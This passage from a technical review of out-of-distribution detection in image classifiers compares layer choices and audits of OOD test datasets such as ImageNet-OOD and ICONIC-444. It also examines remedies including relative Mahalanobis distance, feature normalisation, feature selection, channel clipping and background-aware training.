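The second layer helped most with degraded images and added at most one point for new classes. Hossain and colleagues call the first four sets near-OOD, but they are covariate shifts because they contain known classes in changed conditions. With the full ImageNet as ID data, the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.0% on textures and fell from 98.8% to 98.4% on the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

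Much of the improvement on ImageNet-C came from a better estimate of the covariance. When Hossain and colleagues added the intermediate layer but inverted the covariance matrix in the usual way, the AUROC rose only from 74.9% to 76.1%. It reached 84.4% when they used shrinkage, which moves the covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it. Li and colleagues had improved detection on ImageNet-OOD in a similar way without adding a layer. The extra layer also seems to matter, since AUROC jumped when the method went from one layer to two, although it dropped with three. Without the penultimate layer, the selected layers reached only 73.5%.

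### Depth by type of shift

Choosing a layer by its OOD results inflates the figures even if all layers are equally good. If ten layers each have a true AUROC of 80%, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the ten will average about 83%. Choosing a new layer for each OOD dataset adds a further advantage that a deployed detector can't have, because it has to use one setting for all inputs. The last column of the table marks the comparisons with this advantage. Layers chosen by the selection rules don't have it, although the researchers did look at OOD results when they studied settings such as the number of layers.

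| Type of shift | Best depth | Evidence | Layer chosen with OOD data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, near-OOD, ordinary classifiers | Late layers or logits | Logits beat the best hidden layer in 6 of 12 comparisons (Guglielmo and Masana) | Yes |
| New classes, near-OOD, CLIP | Last layer with a few intermediate ones | AUROC on NINCO rose from 73.5% to 81.0% (Meza De la Jara and colleagues) | No |
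| Far-OOD, ordinary classifiers | Often a hidden layer, at varying depth | Best hidden layer beat logits in 10 of 12 comparisons (Guglielmo and Masana) | Yes |
| Corruption of known classes | Hidden layers, including early ones | Best hidden layer beat logits on all 19 corruptions (Guglielmo and Masana) | Yes |
| Corruption of known classes | Penultimate layer with one intermediate layer | AUROC on ImageNet-C rose from 74.9% to 84.4%, partly through shrinkage (Hossain and colleagues) | No |
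| Medical images, near-OOD and far-OOD averaged | Early layers for tissue, middle layers for brain scans | Final layer was not the best for either (Rai and colleagues) | Yes |
| Unknown objects in road scenes | Late but not last | Layers 16 and 21 of 24 did best with a trained detector (Hölle and colleagues) | Yes |

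## Audits of the test datasets

Layer rankings depend on the OOD test dataset, which may differ from the ID data in resolution, compression or framing as well as in its classes. Suppose photographs of known birds come from one website and photographs of unknown mammals come from another that stores smaller files, so the mammals look slightly blurred after resizing. If a score responds only to blur, and blur shifts it by two standard deviations, its AUROC is 92%, and it would seem to detect new animals well. On sharp photographs of the same mammals from the first website, its AUROC is 50%, no better than chance.

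### New classes from the same source

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a dataset whose classes are new but whose images otherwise differ as little as possible from ImageNet's. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains the thousand standard ImageNet classes, so both sets went through the same collection process.

Most of the work in building ImageNet-OOD was removing classes that might contain known objects. The dataset excludes every category above or below a known class in ImageNet's hierarchy of labels, such as "frozen dessert", because "ice cream" is a known class. It also excludes all living things, since the hierarchy misses some overlaps among them. "Herbivore", for example, includes pictures of cattle but isn't linked to "cattle". Another rule excluded classes that a network could reasonably treat as a variety of something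 known, as a classifier of dogs and vehicles might treat a cat as another animal. Finally, the remaining candidates were inspected by hand, because violas look like violins and most pictures of an aqualung show a scuba diver. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes, but it can't test how well a detector handles unfamiliar animals or plants.

For covariate shift, Yang and colleagues used known classes in changed conditions, including the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and the paintings, toys and sculptures of ImageNet-R. They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The newer scores included ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data, and ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing the energy score. The table gives average AUROCs. OpenImage-O is a set of new classes from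 a different photo collection.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

ViM's lead of 4.3 points over the softmax score on OpenImage-O disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the two scores disagreed most and found that ViM tended to reject pictures that resemble textures, an effect more prominent in OpenImage-O. But the two OOD sets also contain different classes, so the change of source may not explain the whole difference.

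In the last column, ImageNet-R counts as ID because its classes are known. Values below 50% mean that an ordinary photograph of an unknown object usually scores as more familiar than a painting or toy version of a known one. This may be because the painting differs more from ImageNet's images than a photograph of a new class does. To allow for that, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from its closest ImageNet image, using a network trained on other photographs without labels. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC.

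For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for the line's intercept was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for ViM and ReAct didn't overlap either, but those for the softmax score did. Energy, ViM and ReAct therefore responded more strongly to changed appearance than to new classes at a similar distance. The comparison relies on one network's measure of distance, which may give too little or too much weight to style.

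Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random, untrained weights, which have no training distribution to compare an image with. The detectors still tended to reject blurred images and accept noisy ones, so some of the response to corruption doesn't depend on learned features. On ImageNet-OOD, they performed near chance, which suggests that the cleaning left few simple low-level differences between ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet.

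### What later tests found

ImageNet-OOD remains difficult, even for the oracle of Li and colleagues, but newer scores can still improve on simple ones at detecting semantic shift. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested CLIP on ImageNet-OOD and two other sets of new classes. With the ViT-L/14 version, the paper's score improved AUROC by 2.65% and reduced FPR95 by 6.03% compared with maximum concept matching.

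Changed appearance still interferes with detection. One test in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used altered images of known classes as ID data and unaltered images of new classes as OOD data. The energy score had an AUROC of 59.4%, and ViM had 64.7%.

Detectors may respond mainly to appearance, but they also respond to new content when it is different enough. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded subsets of ImageNet-21K by the size of their semantic and covariate shifts. Most detectors did best where the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small, and their AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. A change in appearance doesn't always make detectors more likely to reject an image either, as the noisy images in the untrained networks also showed.

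In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out a disadvantage of the shared source. Many modern networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so they may already have seen images similar to the test images. This doesn't affect Yang and colleagues' results, because their networks had trained only on the thousand standard classes.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) suspect that ImageNet-OOD still contains some covariate shift, and they took their own OOD images from the ImageNet validation set. An earlier re-annotation had left 2,597 of the set's 50,000 images without a valid class, and annotators confirmed that 655 of these clearly show something outside the known classes. One, for example, shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but was originally labelled "electric ray". The best combination of a supervised classifier and a detector accepted 64.4% of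 the 655 images as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold. But the images are in the validation set because people once mistook them for known classes, and 358 of them show close relatives of the original class. The high error rate therefore reflects the objects' similarity to known classes as well as the images' shared source.

### Learning which dataset an image comes from

A detector fitted to OOD examples can learn to recognise the dataset they came from. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this inflates results. They split each OOD dataset in half and tested a detector on the second half, after fitting it either to the first half or to halves of all the other OOD datasets. Both tests used the same ID images, so the difference in AUROC shows how much the detector gained from seeing that particular dataset.

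The ImageNet experiments used 11 networks and five OOD datasets, and the CIFAR-100 experiments used six architectures and six OOD datasets. Most of the detectors were ridge discriminants, which are linear rules with a penalty on large weights. The simplest combined two signals, such as the distance to the nearest class and the length of the feature vector, and larger ones combined up to 13. Others used all the whitened features. VarRatio, a score included for comparison, needs no OOD data. It divides the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the variance of the squared distances to all classes. The table gives AUROCs.

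| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Two signals, linear | 89.22% | 88.47% | 81.30% | 79.32% |
| 13 signals, linear | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 signals, neural network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| All features, linear | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

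With all features, the apparent gain over VarRatio on ImageNet is 9.8 points, but it falls to 2.5 on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. The rate of false acceptances (FPR95) changes even more, rising from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

Lee and Kang conclude that most of the gain from richer sets of signals comes from dataset identity. Moving from two signals to 13 helps on unseen datasets, but less than it appears to under the usual protocol, and on CIFAR-100 it still scores slightly below VarRatio. Replacing the linear rule on 13 signals with networks of up to 540,000 parameters didn't help, and the AUROC on unseen ImageNet OOD datasets fell from 90.15% to 89.81%. The common practice of tuning a single constant on one designated validation dataset barely inflated the results.

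The size of the inflation depends on how differently the datasets deviate from the ID data. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift in mean features from the ID data to OOD dataset $t$, measured in whitened space. A linear rule fitted to that dataset points along $\Delta_t$ and separates the two groups by its full length. A rule fitted to the other datasets points along their average shift, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and captures only the part of $\Delta_t$ in that direction. The loss of separation, in standard deviations, is

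$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

For a shift of three standard deviations and an angle of 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC falls from 98% to 86%. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses across the ImageNet experiments.

In another experiment, Lee and Kang tested what the detectors had learned about each dataset. They fitted one linear rule to an image's distances from all the classes and another to the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Sorting reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. Much of the inflation therefore comes from learning which known classes the OOD images lie near.

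Dataset identity in this sense includes subject matter. A dataset of plants may lie near the known plant classes simply because it shows plants, so the fall in AUROC doesn't prove that the detectors relied on style or background. The fall does affect how to interpret the linear probes described earlier, because Li and colleagues trained and tested their oracle on images from the same OOD dataset. Part of the oracle's lead over ordinary scores may come from information about that dataset that would not help with other new classes. Scores fitted without OOD data have zero inflation by definition, but they can still respond to style, as ViM did.

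### One camera and a masked object

Krumpl and colleagues reduced differences between sources in their ICONIC-444 dataset by photographing every class with one industrial sorting machine. Objects fall past a camera in front of a blue light. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods but also materials such as glass and stones.

The researchers recorded one class at a time, so a change in lighting between sessions could still have revealed the class. To check this, they made two altered copies of the images from seven almond-related classes, one with a uniform blue background and one with the object masked in blue. They trained one ResNet-18 on the original images and one on each altered copy, then tested each network on all three versions. The table gives classification accuracy.

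| Training images | Original | Background removed | Object masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.60% | 91.35% | 13.97% |
| Background removed | 95.79% | 94.97% | 13.97% |
| Object masked | 18.81% | 18.81% | 18.81% |

The first two networks scored 13.97% on masked images, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes, so they couldn't classify the images without the object. But they might have ignored a useful background cue because the object was easier to use. The network trained on masked images is a stronger test because it had only the background to learn from. Its accuracy was identical on all three test sets, probably because it always predicted the same class.

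This check makes it unlikely that the background reveals which of the known classes an image belongs to. It included no OOD images, so it can't rule out a background difference between known and unknown classes. It also can't rule out differences on the object itself, such as exposure. Krumpl and colleagues expect some of these because they set the lighting and camera for food, so glass may come out too bright or too dark. A matching check for detection would mask the objects in both ID and OOD images and test whether the score still separates the two sets, similar to the comparison of empty boxes for object detectors.

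With a nearly uniform background, low-level features mostly describe the object. The best detector on ICONIC-444 was GRAM, which uses correlations between features in intermediate layers. Averaged over four classification tasks and two architectures, its FPR95 on other foods was 35.7%, versus 68.8% for the softmax score. Intermediate features can therefore help with near-OOD data when the low-level variation comes from the object. On images from four public datasets, such as ImageNet and Places365, GRAM's FPR95 was 0.00%, so testing only on those datasets would have made it look almost perfect.

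### Which images a detector should flag

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that detectors should reject only images of new classes. Rejecting an image for its appearance can discard a correct prediction. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier may still correctly label "dog". Detecting new classes also helps with collecting training data, where flagging blurry images would waste an annotator's time.

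The argument for flagging changed appearance is that classifiers often fail in changed conditions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts because these can make a network's results unreliable. Anthony and colleagues argued for flagging ink on skin photographs for the same reason.

A third option is failure detection, where the detector should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong, for any reason. *OODBench* (2026) describes a gradual shift towards this option. Failure detection matches the practical concern about reliability more closely, but the correct decision depends on the classifier, so the same photograph can be ID for one network and OOD for another.

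| Image | Reject new classes only | Also reject changed appearance | Reject classifier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in a forest | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Woodpecker in a car park, classified correctly | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Woodpecker in a car park, misclassified | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Woodpecker in a forest, misclassified | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD. At those thresholds, the softmax score also rejected 53.6% of the corrupted ImageNet-C images that the network had classified correctly, and ViM rejected 85.3%. ViM is the worse detector if the goal is to reject only new classes or only misclassified images, because these rejections are then false alarms, but it is the better one if the goal is to flag corrupted images.

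The ranking of detection scores can also change when no image has an altered appearance. With ImageNet as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data, using the largest logit instead of the softmax score raised the AUROC for new classes from 79.8% to 80.5% but lowered the AUROC for failure detection from 86.9% to 84.1%. Yang and colleagues traced this to ImageNet photographs that the network misclassified. The largest logit improved new-class detection by accepting more of these photographs as ID. It separated new classes from misclassified photographs better than the softmax score did (61.8% against 54.7%), but was no better at separating them from correctly classified ones (86.3% against 86.9%).

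## Trials of remedies

Most remedies for these failures keep the trained network unchanged and alter how the score combines its features. A few change the features or the training images. Because standard benchmarks mix several kinds of shift, a higher AUROC doesn't show that a remedy has reduced the influence of irrelevant features. Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, provide better evidence of whether it has.

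### Subtracting a second distance

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues subtracts a background model's log-likelihood from that of an ordinary model. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* applies the same idea to classifier features. Besides the usual Gaussian for each class, it fits one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their labels. Let $D_k(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$ and $D_0(x)$ the squared distance to the mean of all the training data, computed with the overall covariance. Relative Mahalanobis distance gives the score

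$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_k\,\left[D_k(x) - D_0(x)\right]$$

Up to a constant, the bracket is −2 times the log of the likelihood ratio between the class Gaussian and the overall one.

To see what the subtraction cancels, take one direction in feature space with the overall mean at zero. Let $a$ be the mean of class $k$ there, $w$ the variance within classes and $b$ the variance between class means. If the directions vary independently, an image at position $z$ contributes

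$$\frac{(z-a)^2}{w} - \frac{z^2}{w+b}$$

If the class means coincide, $a$ and $b$ are both zero and the two terms are equal. The direction then contributes nothing, no matter how unusual the image is along it.

Suppose a network classifies four equally common species of bird. Two have long beaks and two have short ones, and in each pair one species lives in forest and the other on water. The class means are ±4 for head shape, 0 for lighting and ±3 for scenery, and each feature has a variance of 1 within each species. The overall variances are then 17, 1 and 10. The table gives each picture's distance to the nearest class, the long-beaked forest bird, whose mean is (4, 0, 3).

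| Picture | Head, lighting, scenery | Class distance | Overall distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker in unusual light | 4, 5, 3 | 25.0 | 26.8 | −1.8 |
| Fox in a forest | 8, 1, 3 | 17.0 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Woodpecker in a car park | 4, 1, 7 | 17.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 |

The ordinary distance is larger for the woodpecker in unusual light than for the fox, and the subtraction corrects this. But the relative distance is still almost as large for the woodpecker in the car park as for the fox, because the subtraction removes only variation that the classes share, and the background helps to separate the species.

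The paper's simulation used 1,024 independent features. Two classes differed only in the first feature, and OOD inputs had values of that feature eight standard deviations beyond the class means. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83.1%, and relative Mahalanobis distance reached 100%. The toy model of Reiss and colleagues predicts a figure close to the first, 83.4%, for such a shift.

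The table compares the two distances on real data. CLINC is a set of short requests sorted by the user's intention. BERT is a text network, which the researchers trained on DNA sequences for the genomics test.

| ID and OOD data | Network | Ordinary | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained | 67.2% | 79.9% |
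| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown bacteria | Convolutional network, trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| Known and unknown bacteria | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| CLINC, other requests | BERT, pretrained | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| CLINC, other requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% |

On genomes, the convolutional network gained almost 16 points, though its 69.0% is only slightly better than the 66.5% of the maximum softmax probability.

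One ablation comes close to isolating the effect of irrelevant directions. On the Wide ResNet, the researchers computed ordinary Mahalanobis distance using only the principal directions with the most variance. AUROC peaked at 79.7% with 76 directions, compared with 75.0% with all of them and 81.1% for relative distance. Leaving out the lower-variance directions thus accounts for more than three quarters of relative distance's improvement. Choosing 76 directions required OOD data, whereas relative distance has no setting to choose. The ablation doesn't identify what the lower-variance directions represent, so they may have nothing to do with the background.

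Relative distance helped little or not at all on most of the fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning alone raised the vision transformer's ordinary Mahalanobis score by 27 points, a larger gain than relative distance gave in any test. The paper conjectures that training on the labels leaves few features that don't distinguish the classes. Shrinking these features would not change the Mahalanobis distance, so fine-tuning would have to remove them completely or enlarge the OOD shift along the others.

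The genome networks did not follow this pattern. The convolutional network's ordinary distance reached 66.2% early in training and fell to 53.1% as accuracy on known bacteria improved, while relative distance rose along with accuracy. BERT's ordinary distance peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning, higher than the final result for relative distance. Relative distance still has a practical advantage because it is steadier, and a user without OOD data would not know when to stop training.

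Later benchmark results are more favourable. Denipitiyage and colleagues list both distances for ResNet-18 networks, with these average AUROCs.

| ID data | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, relative | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 80.2% | 69.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.9% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 88.1% |

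The gains were larger on near-OOD data, as intended, but far-OOD detection also improved. Much of the near-OOD gain made up for a poor starting point. The maximum softmax probability scored 80.3% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and 83.3% with ImageNet-200, slightly higher than relative distance in both cases.

### Removing the length of the features

Feature length can distort a Mahalanobis score even when the network has few irrelevant directions. *Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and does the same to the feature vectors of test images. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction affects the score.

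On SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. Lengthening the OOD vectors improved detection and shortening them made it worse, which is direct evidence that length affects the score.

Black or single-coloured images often activate a network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short and the ordinary score accepts them. The researchers tested 17 kinds of simple synthetic image and counted a failure when the detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. The ordinary score failed on 10 of the 17 kinds with SwinV2 and on 14 with a CLIP transformer, but on none after normalisation.

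Normalisation also brings the features closer to the score's assumption that all classes vary in the same way. On SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the class variances deviate from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The ID photographs that the detector wrongly rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes after normalisation, up from 634, so the errors were spread more evenly.

The main experiment covered 44 networks with ImageNet as ID data and five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95.

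| Distance | Original features | Features of length one |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalisation lowered the error by 7.6 points on average, whereas subtracting the overall distance lowered it by only 0.7. On normalised features, the subtraction raised the error by 4 points. The problem that relative distance solves was evidently not the main one in these networks. The average gain from normalisation would be about 6.6 points without one network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, whose error fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

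Nearest-neighbour distance also uses features of length one, but its average error was 48.9%. Discarding length is therefore not enough to make a good detector, and the covariance matrix still matters.

Three of the 44 networks got worse, by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Two were vision transformers trained with a particular combination of augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian model predicts. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50.

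These results don't test the background explanation. Normalisation keeps every feature direction, including those that respond to backgrounds such as a forest or a car park, and the OOD datasets don't control for background.

### Removing or selecting features

A more direct approach is to take suspect features out. In 2022, Song, Sebe and Wang proposed RankFeat, which removes the strongest pattern from each image's feature map. The map before pooling forms a matrix $X$ with one row per feature and one column per grid cell. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a set of feature strengths $u_i$ and a spatial layout $v_i$, with weight $s_i$. RankFeat subtracts the pattern with the largest weight:

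$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The strongest pattern may well describe the forest in a picture where forest fills 44 of 49 cells, but it probably describes the bird in a close-up of a woodpecker. The rule is based only on strength, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

RankFeat did much worse than the ordinary energy score in the later benchmark results that Denipitiyage and colleagues list. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its AUROC was 61.9% on near-OOD data and 67.1% on far-OOD data, compared with 80.9% and 79.8% for the energy score. With ImageNet-200, its far-OOD AUROC was 38.2%, well below chance, while the energy score reached 90.9%. In these networks, removing the strongest pattern evidently discarded information needed for detection or disturbed the logits in some other way.

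*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* selects features according to the classifier's own use of them. The method, called subspace nearest neighbours, trains the network so that each class's logit uses only the $s$ features that contribute most to it:

$$f_c(x) = \max_{|R|=s}\ \sum_{i\in R} w_{c,i}\,\phi_i(x)$$

Here $w_{c,i}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for class $c$, and $R$ is a set of $s$ features. If four features contribute 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 to "landbird" and $s=2$, the logit is 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 4.5, the sum of all four. The selected features can differ between classes and between images.

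When about a quarter of a DenseNet's 342 features were selected for each class on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 across six OOD datasets fell from 47.2% to 31.3% and AUROC rose from 85.3% to 90.8%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. More than two fifths of the drop in average FPR95 came from one dataset, a version of LSUN, on which FPR95 fell from 66.1% to 24.4%. On near-OOD data, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%.

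The paper also varied the rule for choosing features.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 47.2% | 85.3% |
| Random quarter | 42.2% | 85.0% |
| Least relevant quarter | 64.0% | 80.8% |
| Most relevant quarter | 31.3% | 90.8% |

Selecting features at random lowers FPR95 by 5 points but doesn't improve AUROC. The remaining 11 points of the reduction depend on choosing features that support the class prediction. This is good evidence that the choice of features matters and that having fewer of them isn't enough.

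This result is weaker evidence that irrelevant features had dominated the distances, because the selection applies only to the logits during training, and the detector afterwards uses all 342 features to measure nearest-neighbour distance. Training with the restriction must have changed the features, perhaps by concentrating class information in fewer of them.

The theory in the paper doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the error of a nearest-neighbour density estimate by a term proportional to

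$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + k^{-1/2}$$

for $N$ training images, $k$ neighbours and $m$ features. With 50,000 images and 20 neighbours, the first part is 0.98 for 342 features and 0.91 for 86. Such a small change in an upper bound, with an unknown constant in front, cannot explain a gain of 16 points. Keeping too few features also did harm. Performance dropped when the share fell to 5%, presumably because the features then lacked information about the OOD images.

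Subspace training helped Mahalanobis distance less, lowering its FPR95 from 44.6% to 34.7% on CIFAR-10 but only from 56.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR-100. On Waterbirds, where the background predicts the class, the feature selection could even favour background features, since a forest feature would contribute strongly to the "landbird" logit.

### Clipping each feature to its usual range

Clipping keeps every feature but limits how much an extreme value can affect the logits. ReAct uses one upper limit for all features. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, set a lower and an upper limit for each feature, or channel, and then compute the energy score. For channel $k$, with mean $\mu_k$, standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and skewness $g_k$, the range is

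$$\left[\mu_k - \lambda_k\sigma_k - g_k,\ \ \mu_k + \lambda_k\sigma_k - g_k\right]$$

For a channel with mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.2, skewness 0.1 and $\lambda_k = 1.5$, the range is 0 to 0.6, so an activation of 2.0 becomes 0.6. The skewness term shifts the range because real activations are often lopsided. The width $\lambda_k$ depends on how strongly the channel responds on average and how well it separates the known classes.

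The method measures class separation by combining the variance between class means with their cosine similarity. However, the printed formula takes the cosine similarity of two single numbers, which is always 1 if both are positive. The tested networks produce no negative activations, so unless the code differs from the formula, the cosine term is practically constant and the measure depends almost entirely on the variance.

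The ablation used MobileNet-V2 with ImageNet as ID data. The energy score alone had an FPR95 of 62.4%. LAPS, an earlier clipping method that sets the limits from each channel's mean and spread, reduced it to 35.0%, and the full new method reduced it to 27.6%. Of the new method's three additions, class separation mattered most. FPR95 rose to 33.8% without it, 32.4% without skewness, and 29.0% without activity. Most of the improvement over the energy score therefore comes from clipping by channel, which LAPS already did.

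On all four networks that Gao and colleagues tested, their method had the lowest FPR95 on every OOD dataset except Textures. With ResNet-18, it accepted 44.9% of the texture images, compared with 42.4% for LAPS and 27.2% for DICE, which prunes the weights of the final layer. A rule based on differences between object classes might struggle with surfaces that contain no object. The experiments didn't vary background and object separately, so they can't show whether the clipped activations came from either.

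### Restoring what pooling averages away

Global average pooling can hide a small object before any score sees the features. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, go back to the grid of values before pooling. For each channel they compute the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the grid cells and the maximum $m$. One version of the method replaces the pooled value with the maximum, and the other uses

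$$\phi^{\text{new}}(x) = \mu(x) + \gamma\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. The new vector has as many entries as the old one and can go into an existing score without retraining.

The fox covers five of 49 cells. A muzzle channel might have the value 4 in those five cells and 0 elsewhere, while a foliage channel might have the value 0.41 in every cell.

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum | Mean plus standard deviation |
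|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.41 | 1.21 | 4.00 | 1.62 |
| Foliage | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Pooling can give the same value to a channel that responds strongly to a small region and one that responds weakly to the whole picture. Adding the standard deviation increases the influence of the concentrated response. This increase doesn't depend on what caused the response, so a street lamp in the background could have the same effect as a muzzle.

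With ImageNet as ID data and a Swin-B transformer, the version with the standard deviation lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance, averaged over five far-OOD datasets, from 69.1% to 37.2%. The version with the maximum lowered it only to 66.7% and slightly reduced AUROC.

| OOD data | Nearest neighbours | With standard deviation | With maximum | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 68.0% | 16.0% | 61.7% | 32.9% |
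| SUN | 82.4% | 59.2% | 85.1% | 56.6% |
| Places | 81.0% | 66.2% | 87.9% | 60.0% |
| Textures | 54.5% | 17.7% | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 59.8% | 26.7% | 62.2% | 48.7% |

GEN, a score based on softmax probabilities, remained better on the two scene datasets. Using the maximum alone worsened detection of scenes. On near-OOD data, Hassan and colleagues report that FPR95 fell by 25.5% for Swin-B and 12.0% for ConvNeXt-B, but only 2.6% for ResNet-50.

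These gains complicate the view that scores fail because networks supply too many features. This method, like combining several layers, adds information to the score. Pooling had removed part of the difference between ID and OOD images, and no reweighting of the pooled features could have recovered it. The large gain on Textures may arise because a uniform surface activates all the cells similarly, whereas an object activates some more than others. If so, the score is using information about layout, which does not require the network to recognise the object.

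### Background in training

Networks can be trained to deal with background in two opposite ways. Zhang and Ranganath used weights and a penalty to suppress background features. Ding and Pang added an extra output for ID background, so that the network learns what familiar backgrounds look like and uses this as additional evidence. Both approaches can improve detection because they help with different OOD inputs.

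Suppose one score responds only to the animal and another only to the background, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. New animals shift the animal score by two standard deviations, and unfamiliar scenery shifts the background score by three. The table gives the probability that such an image scores as less familiar than an ordinary training image.

| Picture | Animal score alone | Sum of both scores |
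|---|---|---|
| New animal, familiar scenery | 92% | 84% |
| New animal, unfamiliar scenery | 92% | 99% |
| Known animal, unfamiliar scenery | 50% | 93% |

Adding the background score makes a fox in a car park easier to detect but a fox in a forest harder, because the forest background contributes only noise. For new animals, the sum is better than the animal score alone when the background shifts by more than about 0.83 standard deviations. Whether the last row is a gain depends on whether the detector should flag covariate shift.

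Ding and Pang's gains on datasets with varied backgrounds don't contradict Zhang and Ranganath's finding that suppressing the background helps on Waterbirds. Even an ideal background output would rate the spurious OOD inputs in Waterbirds as familiar, so it wouldn't help detect them.

KIRBY erases the objects from ID photographs and trains on the results as artificial OOD data. A forest photograph with the woodpecker erased is thus an example to reject, which counters the tendency to treat forest as evidence for "landbird". This should help most with empty scenes like those in Waterbirds. But a detector could learn to reject photographs without objects, or to recognise traces of the editing, and still accept a fox in a forest. A fair test would put unknown objects into familiar scenes and apply the same editing to ID and OOD images.

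### Choosing features without OOD data

Li and colleagues' objection about irrelevant features applies to most of these remedies, because one cannot tell from ID data which directions will matter. In the simulation with 1,024 features, for example, if the OOD inputs had moved by the same amount along one of the 1,023 features that the classes share, ordinary Mahalanobis distance would still have reached about 83%, but an exactly estimated relative distance would have been at chance.

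Relative distance, subspace nearest neighbours and the channel ranges of Gao and colleagues all depend on much the same assumption, that features which separate the known classes will also separate unknown classes from known ones. This is plausible for near-OOD data, since a network that distinguishes woodpeckers from ducks by their heads may well detect an unfamiliar head. The CIFAR-100 ablation, in which the most relevant features did far better than random ones, and the ablation with 76 principal directions both support the assumption.

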